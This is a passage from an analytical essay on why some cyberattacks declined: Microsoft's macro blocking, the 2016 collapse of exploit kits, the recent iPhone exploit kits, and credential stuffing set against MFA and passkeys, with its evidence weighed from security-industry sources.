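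An attacker can still try to talk a victim through those steps, so the block is still friction in the strict sense, and Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023) described it the same way. But it is far stronger than the old prompt. If half the victims gave up at each of four steps, one in 16 would finish, compared with one in two when a single click was enough. That would cut p to an eighth of its earlier value, and in the worked example at the start, cutting it to a fifth was enough to turn a profit into a loss.

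The block applies only to Office on Windows. The mark also does not always pass from a downloaded archive or disk image to the document inside, and attackers soon exploited this weakness.

### Two changes and a pause

In 1992, Microsoft introduced a kind of macro with Excel 4.0 that predates VBA, and it never removed it. Attackers used these old macros almost as often as VBA. Microsoft offered a setting to restrict them in July 2021, and Pidgeon announced on 19 January 2022 that this setting had become the default (*Excel 4.0 (XLM) macros now restricted by default for customer protection*, 2022). The dates below come from Microsoft and, for the Excel change, from MSPoweruser's *Microsoft to disable Excel 4.0 macro support by default*.

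| | Excel 4.0 macros off by default | VBA macros from the internet blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tells customers | October 2021 | 7 February 2022 |
| Preview users | – | 12 April 2022 |
| Current Channel, for users who get new features early | Versions first released in October 2021 | 27 July 2022, after a pause |
| Monthly channel for businesses | Versions first released in December 2021 | 11 October 2022 |
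| Slowest channel for businesses | July 2022 (planned) | 10 January 2023 |

It isn't clear whether the Excel default took effect when those versions came out or only with the January announcement. Proofpoint, an email security company, dates the start of the rollout to 2022.

Microsoft withdrew the VBA block in early July 2022, after it had begun to reach the Current Channel. On 6 July, a Microsoft employee wrote that a rollback had started "based on feedback" and apologised that it had begun before any announcement (The Hacker News, 2022). Microsoft never said exactly what customers had complained about. It resumed the block three weeks later with rewritten guidance on files kept on SharePoint and network drives, which suggests that companies had found their own macros blocked.

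### Did the block cause the fall?

In 2021 Proofpoint recorded more than 700 email campaigns that used VBA macros and almost as many that used Excel 4.0 macros, according to Vumetric's *No more macros?* (2023). Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reported that combined use of the two types fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. The company later reported a fall of about two-thirds for 2022 and found hardly any macro campaigns in early 2023. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* says the resulting upheaval among criminals was "largely driven" by Microsoft's blocking of macros.

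Proofpoint saw just under 70 VBA campaigns in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022), a drop of about 70 per cent. Starting from October does not seem to have exaggerated the fall much, since the drop is still about 65 per cent from the 2021 average of about 60 campaigns a month.

In June 2022 the VBA block had reached only preview users and part of the Current Channel, and most companies wouldn't get it until October or later. Most of the decline in macro attacks therefore happened on machines where "Enable Content" still worked. Sherrod DeGrippo, Proofpoint's head of threat research, attributed this to attackers working on ways around the block as soon as Microsoft announced it. Proofpoint's tracking of individual groups supports her explanation, since at least ten of them began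 using Windows shortcut files, one of the substitutes for macros, after February 2022.

But after Microsoft's announcement, VBA campaigns rose slightly across several groups in March and April, before falling in May and June. Perhaps attackers kept using macros while they tested replacements. DeGrippo also said in Dark Reading's *In a Post-Macro World, Container Files Emerge as Malware-Delivery Replacement* that some groups had been using archives and disk images before the announcement, so part of the shift may have started earlier.

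Data from another security company, Netskope, show that much of the decline came earlier. *Microsoft's Macro Reversal Invites a Resurgence of Office Malware* (Canzanese, 2022) reported that Office documents made up 35 per cent of the malware Netskope detected in mid-2021, more than 25 per cent for most of the second half of that year, and less than 15 per cent from February 2022. If the amount of other malware was steady, a drop from 35 to 15 per cent means about two-thirds fewer malicious Office files, which is close to Proofpoint's figure. Most of this drop had happened by about the time Microsoft announced the VBA block, too early for anticipation of the block to have been the main cause.

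The Excel 4.0 change fits these dates better. Customers heard about it in October 2021, and it was in force for some of them by January 2022 at the latest. Nearly half of the macro campaigns in 2021 used Excel 4.0 macros, so losing them could have almost halved the total without any change in VBA. This can't be the whole explanation, since VBA campaigns fell too. Excel 4.0 macros also didn't disappear at once. Their use jumped in March 2022, when the slower business channels were only starting to get the new default. Proofpoint thought the group behind Emotet was the likely reason, so a single busy group can evidently change these monthly counts a good deal.

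The July pause was a small test of how much the block itself mattered. Canzanese expected attackers to "pick up right where they left off", but DeGrippo saw no notable effect. Three weeks was probably too short for groups to rebuild what they had abandoned, especially if they expected the block to return.

The timing of the last part of the decline fits the VBA block well. About 21 VBA campaigns a month remained in June 2022, and they had nearly vanished by early 2023, just after the block reached the business channels. The evidence suggests that Microsoft's two new defaults caused most of the decline, first the Excel change and later the VBA block, and that much of the effect came before the changes reached people's machines. The evidence is weaker than it is for AutoRun, because neither Proofpoint nor Netskope separated machines with the new defaults from machines without them.

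Proofpoint's figures also count campaigns rather than infections. They include only campaigns that its researchers examined by hand, in email that Proofpoint can see, and a small campaign counts as much as a huge one. Other companies' data support the direction of the change more than its size. Sophos detected fewer files in common Office formats between April and September 2022, but Wixey thought it too early to call the shift permanent. Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* credits the block with a 32 per cent fall in known malware files in 2022, but that category isn't limited to macros, and the company's count of all malware files rose by 29 per cent.

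Proofpoint's series ends in March 2023, so it doesn't show whether macro malware revived in 2025 or 2026. Microsoft's current guidance still describes macros as "a common way" for attackers to get in, but the same passage describes the block as a change in progress, so it probably dates from 2022. Macro malware has revived before, but the last revival followed a change that made macros easier to run, and the 2022 block is still the default.

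## Did exploit kits die because browsers changed or because their makers were arrested?

Unlike malicious macros, which needed the victim to click a button, exploit kits could infect a computer when its owner merely opened a web page. Criminals rented these kits from one another for about ten years. In the first half of 2016, kit traffic fell by more than 90 per cent. This may be another success for architectural change, because browser makers were cutting off the software that kits attacked. Arrests may also explain the fall, because the two leading kits disappeared within weeks of each other that spring, around the time that Russian police arrested people suspected of running one of them.

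### How the rental business worked

*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes how an infection typically began when someone visited a hacked website. Hidden code sent the browser through several other pages to a server that ran the kit. The kit checked the visitor's operating system, browser and plug-ins (add-on programs such as Flash and Java that browsers used for video and games), then sent a matching exploit. If the exploit worked, the computer downloaded and ran the payload, the malware the renter had chosen.

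Renters did not have to understand exploits. The kit's author kept the exploits up to date and ran the server, while the renter supplied the malware and the visitors. Renters could also buy those visitors. One broker paid website owners $0.80 to $3 per thousand visits and sent the traffic to Blackhole, the most popular kit of the time. Blackhole cost up to $500 a month to rent and accounted for 29 per cent of the malicious web addresses that Grier and colleagues studied. Screenshots of its control panel showed infection rates of 9 to 14 per cent.

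Prices later rose. Recorded Future's *Exploit Kits, Though in Decline, Remain Powerful Tool for Delivering Malware* (2020) lists the RIG kit at $1,200 a month in December 2019, when its seller claimed it infected 10 to 15 per cent of visitors. The rival Fallout kit rose from $900 to $1,300 a month, and its seller accepted no more than 25 clients at a time.

The profit formula shows how far the infection rate would have to fall to ruin this business. Suppose a renter pays $3 per thousand visits, infects 10 per cent of the visitors and resells each infected computer for 10 cents, the low end of Herley's price range. Every thousand visits brings in $10, or $7 after paying for the traffic, so the renter needs about 71,000 visits to cover a month's rent of $500. Below an infection rate of 3 per cent, the traffic costs more than the infections earn. But from mid-2015 Angler, by then the leading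 kit, mainly delivered ransomware, according to Sophos' *Is the Angler exploit kit dead?* (2016). If ransomware earned an average of $1 per infected computer, a hypothetical figure, the infections would cover the cost of the traffic at rates as low as 0.3 per cent.

### The collapse of 2016

By May 2016, exploit kit activity was 94 per cent below its January high, according to Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?* (2017). It recovered slightly later that year, but in early 2017 it was still about a tenth of its level a year earlier.

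SecurityWeek's *Exploit Kit Activity Down 96% Since April* (2016) reports that Nuclear, one of the two leading kits, disappeared around the end of April, soon after the security company Check Point published an analysis of its servers. Angler, which had carried about two-thirds of all kit traffic in the first three months of the year, declined steadily from early April and stopped on 7 June. Proofpoint's researchers found that most of Angler's customers had moved to two smaller kits, Neutrino and RIG, but that two major groups seemed to be suspending their campaigns.

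Although Neutrino and RIG were growing, all the surviving kits together carried only 4 per cent as much traffic in June as exploit kits had carried in early April. Unless other small kits shrank a great deal, Angler and Nuclear must have carried nearly all of April's traffic, so their disappearance explains nearly all of the fall. It is harder to explain why the surviving kits did not take over that traffic.

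### What browser makers changed

| Date | Change | What it took from the kits |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Chrome launches with silent updates and a sandbox | Outdated browsers, and control of the whole computer through one flaw |
| September 2014 | Internet Explorer blocks outdated Java | The plug-in that kits attacked most |
| Late 2014 | Internet Explorer blocks outdated Silverlight | A less common target |
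| July 2015 | Firefox starts blocking Flash versions with known flaws | Some Flash attacks on Firefox users |
| September 2015 | Chrome drops the interface that Java and Silverlight need | Both plug-ins in Chrome, whatever their version |
| September to December 2016 | Chrome blocks most Flash, then makes sites ask permission to run it | Flash attacks that need no click |
| October 2016 | Internet Explorer blocks outdated Flash | Known Flash flaws |
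| End of 2020 | Adobe ends support for Flash and Chrome removes it | Flash altogether |

Java provides the clearest test of what happened when a browser maker blocked a target. In 2013 it accounted for 84.6 to 98.5 per cent of the exploit kit attacks that Microsoft detected each month (Microsoft, *Internet Explorer begins blocking out-of-date ActiveX controls*, 2014). Microsoft shipped a feature to block outdated Java on 12 August 2014 but delayed the blocking until 9 September, after customers asked for more time (Microsoft, *Internet Explorer to begin blocking out-of-date ActiveX controls*, 2014). It then extended the blocking to outdated versions of Silverlight, its rival to Flash (Condon and Bawa, *October 2014 updates and a preview of changes*, 2014).

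In *After Flash, what will exploit kits focus on next?*, Duncan (2015) listed the last date he had seen a Java exploit from each of six kits. All six dates fall between 15 August and 25 September 2014, and four come before the blocking began. Attackers may have reacted to the announcement, as they later did with macros. However, Duncan did not connect the dates to the announcement. Kits also tended to adopt the same new exploits at about the same time, so a general move to better Flash exploits could also explain the dates.

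Either way, losing Java did not shrink the business. Kits attacked Flash instead, and Proofpoint put the recent peak of their activity in 2015.

Flash use on the web was already falling. Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome* reports that 80 per cent of desktop Chrome users visited a site with Flash each day in mid-2014, but only 17 per cent did by July 2017. Fudzilla's *Flash gets old and runs out of steam* (2018) puts the share below 8 per cent in early 2018. Interpolating between the first two figures gives a share for January 2016 of 37 per cent if it fell by a constant proportion, or 49 per cent if it fell by a constant amount.

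Lower usage of Flash let browser makers block it without breaking much of the web. The decline did not protect anyone by itself, because a kit's own page could still load Flash in any browser that ran it without asking. Under "click-to-play", a plug-in runs only if the user agrees, so an attack that was once silent now needs the victim's help.

But the strongest limits came too late to have started the collapse. In August 2016, Chrome was still a month away from blocking most Flash (Fortune, 2016), and Internet Explorer did not block outdated versions of Flash until 11 October (Microsoft, 2016). In March of that year, Sean Sullivan predicted in F-Secure's *Are Exploit Kits Doomed?* (2016) that Flash would be useless to kits by spring 2017, but kit traffic collapsed a year earlier. Blocking Flash could have caused the collapse only if criminals gave up a working method months in advance.

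Silent updates fit the timing slightly better because they had been spreading for years. Kits mostly used flaws that already had a patch, which worked as long as many computers went weeks or months without updating. An automatic update is still only a patch, but making it the default shortens the time in which an exploit earns money, so kit makers need new exploits more often.

Proofpoint considered the shortage of new exploits a more important cause than the arrests. In May 2017 it noted that no kit had used a flaw patched later than 12 May 2016, so any computer fully updated within the past year was safe from commercial kits. The shortage cannot explain the original fall, most of which happened before the supply of new exploits stopped. It may even have resulted from Angler's disappearance, since Angler had been quick to adopt Flash zero-days. But it does help explain why the remaining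 kits did not recover.

Sandboxes make each exploit harder to build. A sandbox runs a web page with so few privileges that an attacker who takes over the page still cannot install anything on the computer. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes the chain of flaws needed to get past one on an iPhone. One flaw lets the attacker run code inside the browser, others let that code out of the sandbox, and another gives it control of the core of the operating system. Patching any of these flaws breaks the chain until the attacker finds a replacement. If each flaw had an 80 per cent chance of staying unpatched for six months, independently of the others, a chain of six would have about a one in four chance of lasting that long.

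### Two police operations with different results

In October 2013, Russian police arrested the suspected author of Blackhole, who used the name Paunch. The arrest ended Blackhole, but other exploit kits continued. Without Paunch, Blackhole got no new exploits, and its users soon switched to kits such as Angler, according to Packet Storm. Angler appeared only in late 2013, but by May 2015 it accounted for more than 80 per cent of the kits that Sophos detected.

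At the start of June 2016, Russian authorities announced the arrest of 50 people suspected of using malware called Lurk to steal nearly $50 million. The Angler exploit kit vanished within days, and researchers concluded that the same people had probably been involved in running it. Sophos also thought this was likely but warned that the timing did not prove it. The arrests also cannot explain why Angler had been declining since early April, unless its operators already knew that the police were investigating them.

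The price of spreading malware through Neutrino rose by about 20 per cent, which suggests that Angler's customers were looking for a replacement. Yet Neutrino and RIG grew only modestly, and total traffic stayed low. After Blackhole, by contrast, another kit had taken the lead within two years. The difference suggests that arrests alone don't end this kind of attack, and that by 2016 something was making it harder for successors to grow. More frequent updates and the decline of plug-ins are plausible causes.

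Browser changes are not the only difference between the two cases. In 2016 Nuclear disappeared as well as Angler, so the market lost both of its main suppliers at once. Recorded Future adds that the arrests included people behind two large campaigns that favoured RIG, so Angler's rivals would have lost some customers too. Criminals also had a better alternative in 2016, because macro malware sent by email had revived after 2013. Any of these differences could have prevented a recovery even if browsers had stayed the same, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

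Regional differences give some independent support to the update explanation. Proofpoint reported that many kits were more effective in regions where software piracy was common, because unlicensed copies of Windows did not get regular updates. An arrest in Russia takes a kit away from renters everywhere, so it cannot explain why the remaining kits worked better on unpatched computers. But Proofpoint gave no infection rates for patched and unpatched computers, so this comparison is much weaker than the one for AutoRun.

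Most likely, the loss of Angler and Nuclear caused the sudden drop, and changes to browsers and plug-ins did much to prevent a recovery.

### Fewer customers, or better hidden kits?

Recorded Future, which follows criminal forums, said the reason for the decline in kits was unknown but thought they had probably lost paying clients. Ransomware gangs were moving from indiscriminate infection to attacks on large organisations, and buying access to a company's network from another criminal was easier than waiting for an employee to visit a malicious web page. Other criminals had turned to deceiving people by email.

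It is hard to tell whether customers left exploit kits because browser changes made the kits infect fewer computers or because something else paid better. RIG's advertised infection rate of 10 to 15 per cent in 2019 was no lower than Blackhole's rate in 2012, but this is only weak evidence for the second explanation. The figure comes from an advertisement, and even if it is true, renters may have reached it by sending the kit only visitors with old browsers. As those visitors became scarcer, each would have cost more to find, so browser changes could have raised attackers' costs without lowering the advertised rate.

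Recorded Future also found that some kits had gone private. Their developers sold them through closed groups or worked directly for a ransomware gang, which left little trace on public forums. This can exaggerate the decline in Recorded Future's own data, which count forum discussions and peak in 2017 and 2018 for RIG, Fallout and a third kit. It explains Proofpoint's figures less well, because they measure attacks. Those figures should still have included a private kit used on a large scale, although they might have missed one used against a few companies.

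New kits kept appearing, but in smaller numbers. Recorded Future counted ten in 2017, five in 2018 and four in 2019. Fallout's seller last posted in May 2020, and RIG's seller announced an indefinite break that September.

### What the old kits could still attack

The kits that survived relied on computers that nobody had updated. In 2018 five of them still used an Internet Explorer flaw from 2016. In 2020 a group that Malwarebytes calls Malsmoke sent visitors from adult websites to the Fallout kit, which attacked one flaw in Internet Explorer and one in Flash, both patched long before. Even Blackhole reappeared in a later campaign with its old exploits for Java and PDF files.

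Exploits for fully updated devices did not disappear either, but they became too valuable to use on everyone, because each use risks revealing the flaw to the software's maker, who can then patch it. Governments and the surveillance companies that supply them can accept that risk to target one person. In September 2026, for example, Apple patched a zero-day in its graphics software after what it called an "extremely sophisticated attack" (Kovacs, 2026, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*).

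### The return on iPhones

iPhones never ran Flash or Java in the browser, and they have both a sandbox and automatic updates. Even so, criminals now use exploit kits against them on a large scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces how one of these kits passed from spies to thieves. In February 2025 a surveillance company's customer was using parts of it against selected targets. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites, still attacking only chosen visitors. By the end of the year, criminals had put the complete kit on a large number of fake Chinese finance sites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones from any country and looked for cryptocurrency wallets.

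Coruna contains 23 exploits in five complete chains for iOS versions 13 to 17.2.1. Google does not know how the criminals got it but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. The mobile security company iVerify called Coruna's use the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones, according to The Hacker News (2026).

A newer kit, DarkSword, combines six flaws to attack iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several surveillance companies and suspected state-backed groups have used it since at least November 2025. A version leaked onto the internet a week after researchers identified the kit, according to Schneier's *DarkSword Malware* (2026).

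This shows a limit of sandboxes as a defence against industrialized attack. They raise the fixed cost F of developing an exploit, but only the first attacker pays it. Once the exploit chain leaks or is resold, other criminals can use it cheaply, and it keeps working on every phone whose owner has not updated it. Attackers can also steal cryptocurrency, which makes each victim worth far more to them than an infected PC once was.

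The trade in web visitors has revived too. Helme found in *DeadTag* (2026) that someone had bought more than 660 expired web addresses from which thousands of sites still loaded old advertising or visitor-tracking code. Whoever owns one of these addresses can run new code on every site that still loads from it. The buyer appeared to sell visitors to the highest bidder. Most went to scams, but some iPhone users went to Coruna or DarkSword. Roshan and Stein linked more than 480 web addresses to a separate operation that bought advertisements to bring in victims from over 47 countries. In November 2026 a third set of attackers was using 3,821 Philippine casino sites to deliver both kits, according to ThreatRoundup's *3,821 Philippine Casino Sites Hide an iPhone Exploit Frame* (2026).

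These figures show how widely the kits are distributed but not how many phones they have infected. Helme estimated that the sites loading the expired addresses receive 135 million visits a month, but those visits come from every kind of device, and the operator's code ignores most of them. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) cites a security report in which criminal attacks made up most of the iPhone spyware detected. That indicates a change in who is attacking, but a company can count only the infections it finds.

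Updating iOS still protects phones against both kits. Google found that Coruna fails on the latest iOS, and the casino sites send no exploit to phones with iOS 26. Attackers seem to want to reach newer versions, though. Code that Roshan and Stein found on an exposed server has a branch for phones already patched against DarkSword, and it names a file for iOS 26.3. The file was missing, so it isn't clear whether the attackers have a working exploit for that version.

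App makers have begun to press people to update. In late November 2026, WhatsApp announced that over the following weeks it would require everyone with a vulnerable version of iOS to install a newer one, whether or not it had detected an attack on their phone. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) named Coruna and DarkSword as the likely reason. Apple had already fixed the flaws they exploited, but enough people still used old versions for criminals to profit from attacking them.

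## Has credential stuffing ended?

Updating software does not stop credential stuffing, because the attack doesn't depend on a software flaw. Attackers get usernames and passwords from a break-in at one company, or from malware on people's computers, and try them on other companies' sites. When a username and password are correct, the site responds as it would to the account's owner. Password spraying is a similar attack that tries a few very common passwords on many accounts.

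Credential stuffing has not ended. In August 2026 the clothing retailer ASOS said that attackers had opened customers' accounts with credentials stolen elsewhere, exposing the data of an estimated 138,828 people (Abdullahi, *ASOS Account Takeover Attack Exposes Data of 138,828 Customers*, 2026). *Telus Warns Customers of Account Breaches* (Kovacs, 2026) described a campaign of several months in which attackers used stolen credentials to reach the personal data and billing records of subscribers to Telus, a Canadian telephone company. In October the pizza chain Domino's was also warning its customers about credential stuffing (Arntz, *Domino’s customers targeted in credential stuffing attacks*, 2026).

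Most credential stuffing attempts fail against accounts that require more than a password. Sites have been able to require this for years, but many accounts can still be opened with a password alone.

### Why passwords are so cheap to attack

Langlois (2025), in *Additional 2025 DBIR research on credential stuffing*, describes how criminals collect leaked username and password pairs into long lists, which they share or sell. They then use software to try each pair on a chosen site, usually only once per account and through other people's computers. A single attempt looks much like an ordinary login, so locking an account after several wrong guesses doesn't help.

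The lists are useful because people reuse passwords. Langlois, a data scientist at Verizon, found that on computers infected with password-stealing malware, only 49 per cent of the median user's saved passwords were distinct. People who catch such malware may be less careful than most. Radwan and Zejnilovic, in *Password reuse is rampant*, used data from Cloudflare, a company that protects about a fifth of the web. In late 2024, 41 per cent of successful human logins in their data involved a leaked password. But Cloudflare matched only the password, not the username, so the figure includes people with common passwords even if nobody ever stole theirs. Cloudflare also counted a login as successful if the site sent a standard "OK" reply, which some sites send even with an error page.

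Spraying depends on different people choosing the same password. The most common passwords are used on only 0.5 to 1 per cent of accounts, according to Microsoft's *Azure AD and ADFS best practices*, but that still gives the attacker a few successes per thousand accounts without a leaked list.

The number of attempts is very large. Akamai, which delivers web traffic for other companies, detected more than 8.3 billion malicious logins in two months (Akamai 2018). Microsoft blocked 7,000 password attacks a second in its 2024 financial year, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*. Langlois found that credential stuffing made up 19 per cent of all sign-in attempts on the median day at the companies he studied, and 44 per cent on the worst day. These figures measure different things, so they can't show a trend.

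Attackers keep going because credential stuffing can be profitable. Suppose they try a million people's leaked usernames and passwords at an online shop. If 2 per cent of those people have an account there, and a quarter of those account holders used the same password, the attackers get into 5,000 accounts. If each account is worth $1 to them and the campaign costs $300, they make a profit of $4,700.

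If the shop starts asking some customers for a second proof of identity, the attack becomes impossible on their accounts, but it stays profitable until 94 per cent of accounts are protected. In the worked example at the start, a new default ended the profit at 50 per cent, because each attempt cost more relative to what it earned.

Attackers can also try the same list of stolen logins on a site with weaker defences. A 2023 study of 208 popular websites by Gavazzi and colleagues found that only about 42 per cent offered a second authentication factor, according to *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024).

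### Codes, approvals and passkeys

Multifactor authentication (MFA) means asking for a second kind of proof, usually that the person has a particular phone. If the site uses text messages, it checks the password, then sends a random code to the phone number on record for the user to type in. With an authenticator app, the app and the site store the same secret at set-up. Each later computes a short code from that secret and the current time, so the code changes every 30 to 60 seconds. With push approval, the site sends a notification to the user's phone, and the user taps to allow or refuse the login.

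All of these defeat plain credential stuffing, because a list of leaked passwords doesn't give an attacker the code or the phone. But if someone types a code into a fake page, the attacker behind that page can use it on the real site until it expires.

A passkey can replace the password altogether. It works like this:

1. At set-up, the user's device creates a pair of matching keys for that site. It keeps the private key, or copies it securely to the owner's other devices, and gives the site the public key.
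2. At each sign-in, the site sends a new random number.
3. The browser passes the number to the device, along with the address of the site it is connected to.
4. The device looks for a passkey made for that address and asks the owner to unlock it with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
5. The device signs the number and the address with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

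A thief who records a signature can't use it again, because the next sign-in needs a signature on a different number. Stealing the site's database doesn't help either, since public keys can check signatures but not make them. Because the device makes a new pair of keys for every site, a break-in at one company gives attackers nothing to try at another.

The address check protects people from fake pages. A page that imitates a bank has a different address from the bank, so the device finds no passkey for it. The browser supplies the address, so even a victim who is fooled can't change it. Passing the bank's random number through the fake page fails for the same reason. A passkey is therefore a hard barrier against both stuffing and fake pages. A code is also a hard barrier against stuffing, but it is only friction against a criminal who can persuade the victim to type it in.

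### How much does a second factor help?

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated that MFA cut the risk of a break-in on Microsoft business accounts by 99.22 per cent. They began with accounts under review for suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists checked the logs of a sample and confirmed 1,525 break-ins on accounts with MFA and 15,195 on accounts without it.

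Nobody could review every account, so Meyer and colleagues used the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists use for things that people under-report:

estimated total = confirmed cases ÷ share of the population that the reviews cover

| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed break-ins | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share covered | 2.20 to 3.01 per cent | 0.18 to 0.26 per cent |
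| Estimated total break-ins | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of all such accounts | 0.0079 per cent | 1.0071 per cent |

The risk with MFA is 0.78 per cent of the risk without it, which gives the 99.22 per cent reduction. This figure depends heavily on the estimated coverage of the reviews, which is more than ten times as high for accounts with MFA. If the reviews had covered the same share of both groups, the same confirmed cases would imply a reduction of about 91 per cent. The paper's other headline figure, that more than 99.99 per cent of accounts with MFA stayed safe, is less impressive than it sounds, because about 99 per cent of those without it did too.

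Meyer and colleagues also studied 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked. They found 7,861 with MFA on which an attacker had certainly tried the leaked password. MFA stopped 98.56 per cent of these attacks, so about 113 succeeded. Text codes failed in 1.66 per cent of cases and Microsoft's authenticator app in just under 1 per cent. They call this a 98.56 per cent reduction in risk, but they did not compare these accounts with similar ones that lacked MFA. The share of attacks stopped would nearly equal the reduction in risk if a correct password almost always opens an account without MFA, which seems likely.

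The 99.22 per cent figure has a bigger problem with selection. Nobody assigned MFA at random, and companies that require it probably take other precautions, which would exaggerate its effect. On the other hand, companies may first protect their most valuable accounts, which attackers try harder to get into, and that would understate its effect. The reviews also started from suspicious activity, so they could miss an intruder who got past MFA and then behaved like the owner. Attackers have little reason to work on defeating MFA while hundreds of millions of accounts have only a password, but they would probably put more effort into it if everyone had MFA. All the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells the protection they were measuring.

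The leaked-password result is the better evidence on credential stuffing. It avoids some of these problems because every account in it faced an attacker who already had the password.

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined the extra checks that Google makes when a login looks suspicious. The data, from early 2018, covered 300,000 checks shown to bots, about 51,000 shown to phishers and 453 shown to attackers targeting particular people. The table gives the percentage of each type of attack that each check stopped, with large margins of error in brackets.

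| Check | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100 | 99 | 90 (±9) |
| Code by text message | 100 | 96 | 76 (±6) |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100 | 92 | – |
| Naming the backup email address | 73 | 68 | 79 (±26) |
| Naming the phone number on record | 100 (±16) | 26 | 50 (±20) |
| Naming the last login location | 100 (±28) | 10 | – |

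Of the attackers studied, bots are the closest match to credential stuffing, and none got past a check that required a phone or a second email account. Some may never have tried, since a bot that only tests passwords can stop there and leave the next step to a person. Doerfler and colleagues therefore warn that their results probably underestimate what bots can do.

Targeted attackers did better because they could spend more time on each victim. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), Google's summary of the study, reports that hackers for hire charged about $750 to break into one account. It estimates that only one user in a million faces this level of risk, which fits Herley's argument that most people aren't worth a targeted attack.

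Google had reason not to require these checks at every login, because they would have locked out many of its users. In an experiment, 38 per cent of users did not have their phone to hand when asked for it. More than 97 per cent of users who saw a check got into their accounts within a short time, but at a company with a billion users, the rest would still be a great many people.

### The old protocols

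A second factor doesn't protect an account if attackers can log in somewhere that doesn't require it. Older email programs use protocols such as POP and IMAP, which in their original form accept only a name and password. An attacker with the password could log in through one of these protocols even if the account required a code in the browser.

*New tools to block legacy authentication in your organization* (Weinert, 2020) reported that more than 99 per cent of password spraying and more than 97 per cent of credential stuffing against Microsoft's business accounts used old login protocols. Okta's *Just How Risky is Legacy Authentication?* cites US government warnings that Russia's foreign intelligence service had been spraying such accounts since at least 2018, with software that posed as old versions of Outlook and Apple's mail program. According to Specops, a password security company,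 a break-in at Microsoft itself began when attackers sprayed an old test account.

Weinert found that organisations that had turned off the old protocols had 67 per cent fewer compromised accounts, though they may also have been more careful in other ways. Microsoft was too optimistic when it said in its guidance that spraying and stuffing "would stop" once the old protocols were off. Attackers can send the same passwords through newer channels, and Microsoft later saw some of them doing so. The newer channels can require a second factor, but only if the organisation has turned it on. By 2024, 41 per cent of Microsoft's enterprise customers used MFA.

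Microsoft had planned to remove the old login method from Exchange Online, its hosted email service, in October 2020, but did not begin to disable it permanently until 1 October 2022. Password spraying and other password guessing still made up more than 97 per cent of the identity attacks that Microsoft (2025) detected between April and June 2025.

Success may have become rarer, though. Microsoft once estimated that password spraying succeeded against 1 per cent of accounts. In a later campaign, attackers sprayed more than 80,000 Microsoft accounts and got into only a few, according to TechRadar's *Over 80,000 Microsoft Entra ID accounts hit by password spraying attacks*. A 1 per cent success rate would have got them into about 800. One campaign is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with attackers getting into fewer accounts with passwords alone. Stolen credentials also stopped being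 the most common first way into company networks in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

### Five billion passkeys, and the passwords beside them

FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports 5 billion passkeys in active use. The alliance, an industry group that develops and promotes the passkey standard, also commissioned a survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries. In the survey, 75 per cent said they had set up a passkey on at least some accounts, and 49 per cent said they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time. Some respondents may have confused using a passkey with unlocking a saved password by fingerprint.

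Neither number shows how many accounts no longer accept a password, which is what matters for credential stuffing. Someone may sign in with a passkey every day while the old password stays valid. An attacker who has that password can still get in with it unless the site requires a second factor with it. A third of those surveyed had learned in the past year that someone had broken into one of their accounts or that their data had leaked.

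The alliance also surveyed 1,400 organisations with at least 500 employees. Although 68 per cent had introduced passkeys or were rolling out or testing them, only 30 per cent said a passkey was their employees' most common way to sign in. Some 57 per cent still relied mainly on methods that a fake page can defeat. Most of this group added a code or a push approval to the password, which would stop plain credential stuffing, but 11 per cent of all organisations used only a password. Those that still had passwords gave three main reasons: their current MFA seemed good enough, old systems might not work with passkeys, and employees might lose access to their accounts.

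Sign-in defaults have begun to change. Google made passkeys the default sign-in option for personal accounts in October 2023, and since May 2025 people opening a new personal Microsoft account have not had to create a password. Microsoft's change is architectural, because credential stuffing and password spraying can't work against an account that has no password. But it covers only new accounts, and owners of older ones have to remove their passwords themselves. The AutoRun update, by contrast, reached hundreds of millions of existing computers within a year.

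Microsoft is testing a setting for business accounts that asks for the strongest sign-in method a user has registered, so that someone with a passkey sees the passkey prompt first. This will get more people to use their passkeys, but it won't keep attackers out if the account still accepts a password on its own.

### Ways round a passkey

In a relayed login, the victim signs in on a fake page that immediately passes everything they enter, including the one-time code, to the real site. Doerfler and colleagues found that phishers got past 4 per cent of text codes but only 1 per cent of phone prompts. They thought this was because the prompt shows the location and type of device used for the login, which gives the victim a chance to notice the attack. A passkey's address check stops the relay completely, but if the account also accepts a password and a code, the fake page can ask for those instead.

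Attackers can also get into an account after the victim has signed in. At sign-in, the site gives the browser a token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in from one page to the next. Malware on the victim's computer can copy the token, and the attacker can then use it elsewhere without signing in, unless the site ties the session to one device. A passkey can't prevent this because it is used only to sign in, before the token exists.

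In Microsoft's 2025 figures, token theft by malware was 2.4 per cent of detected identity attacks, and relayed logins were 0.24 per cent. These are shares of alerts, not of successful break-ins, and a stolen token is much more likely to work than a guessed password. Token theft would cause more break-ins than password guessing if each attempt were more than about 40 times as likely to succeed. For relayed logins, the threshold is about 400 times.

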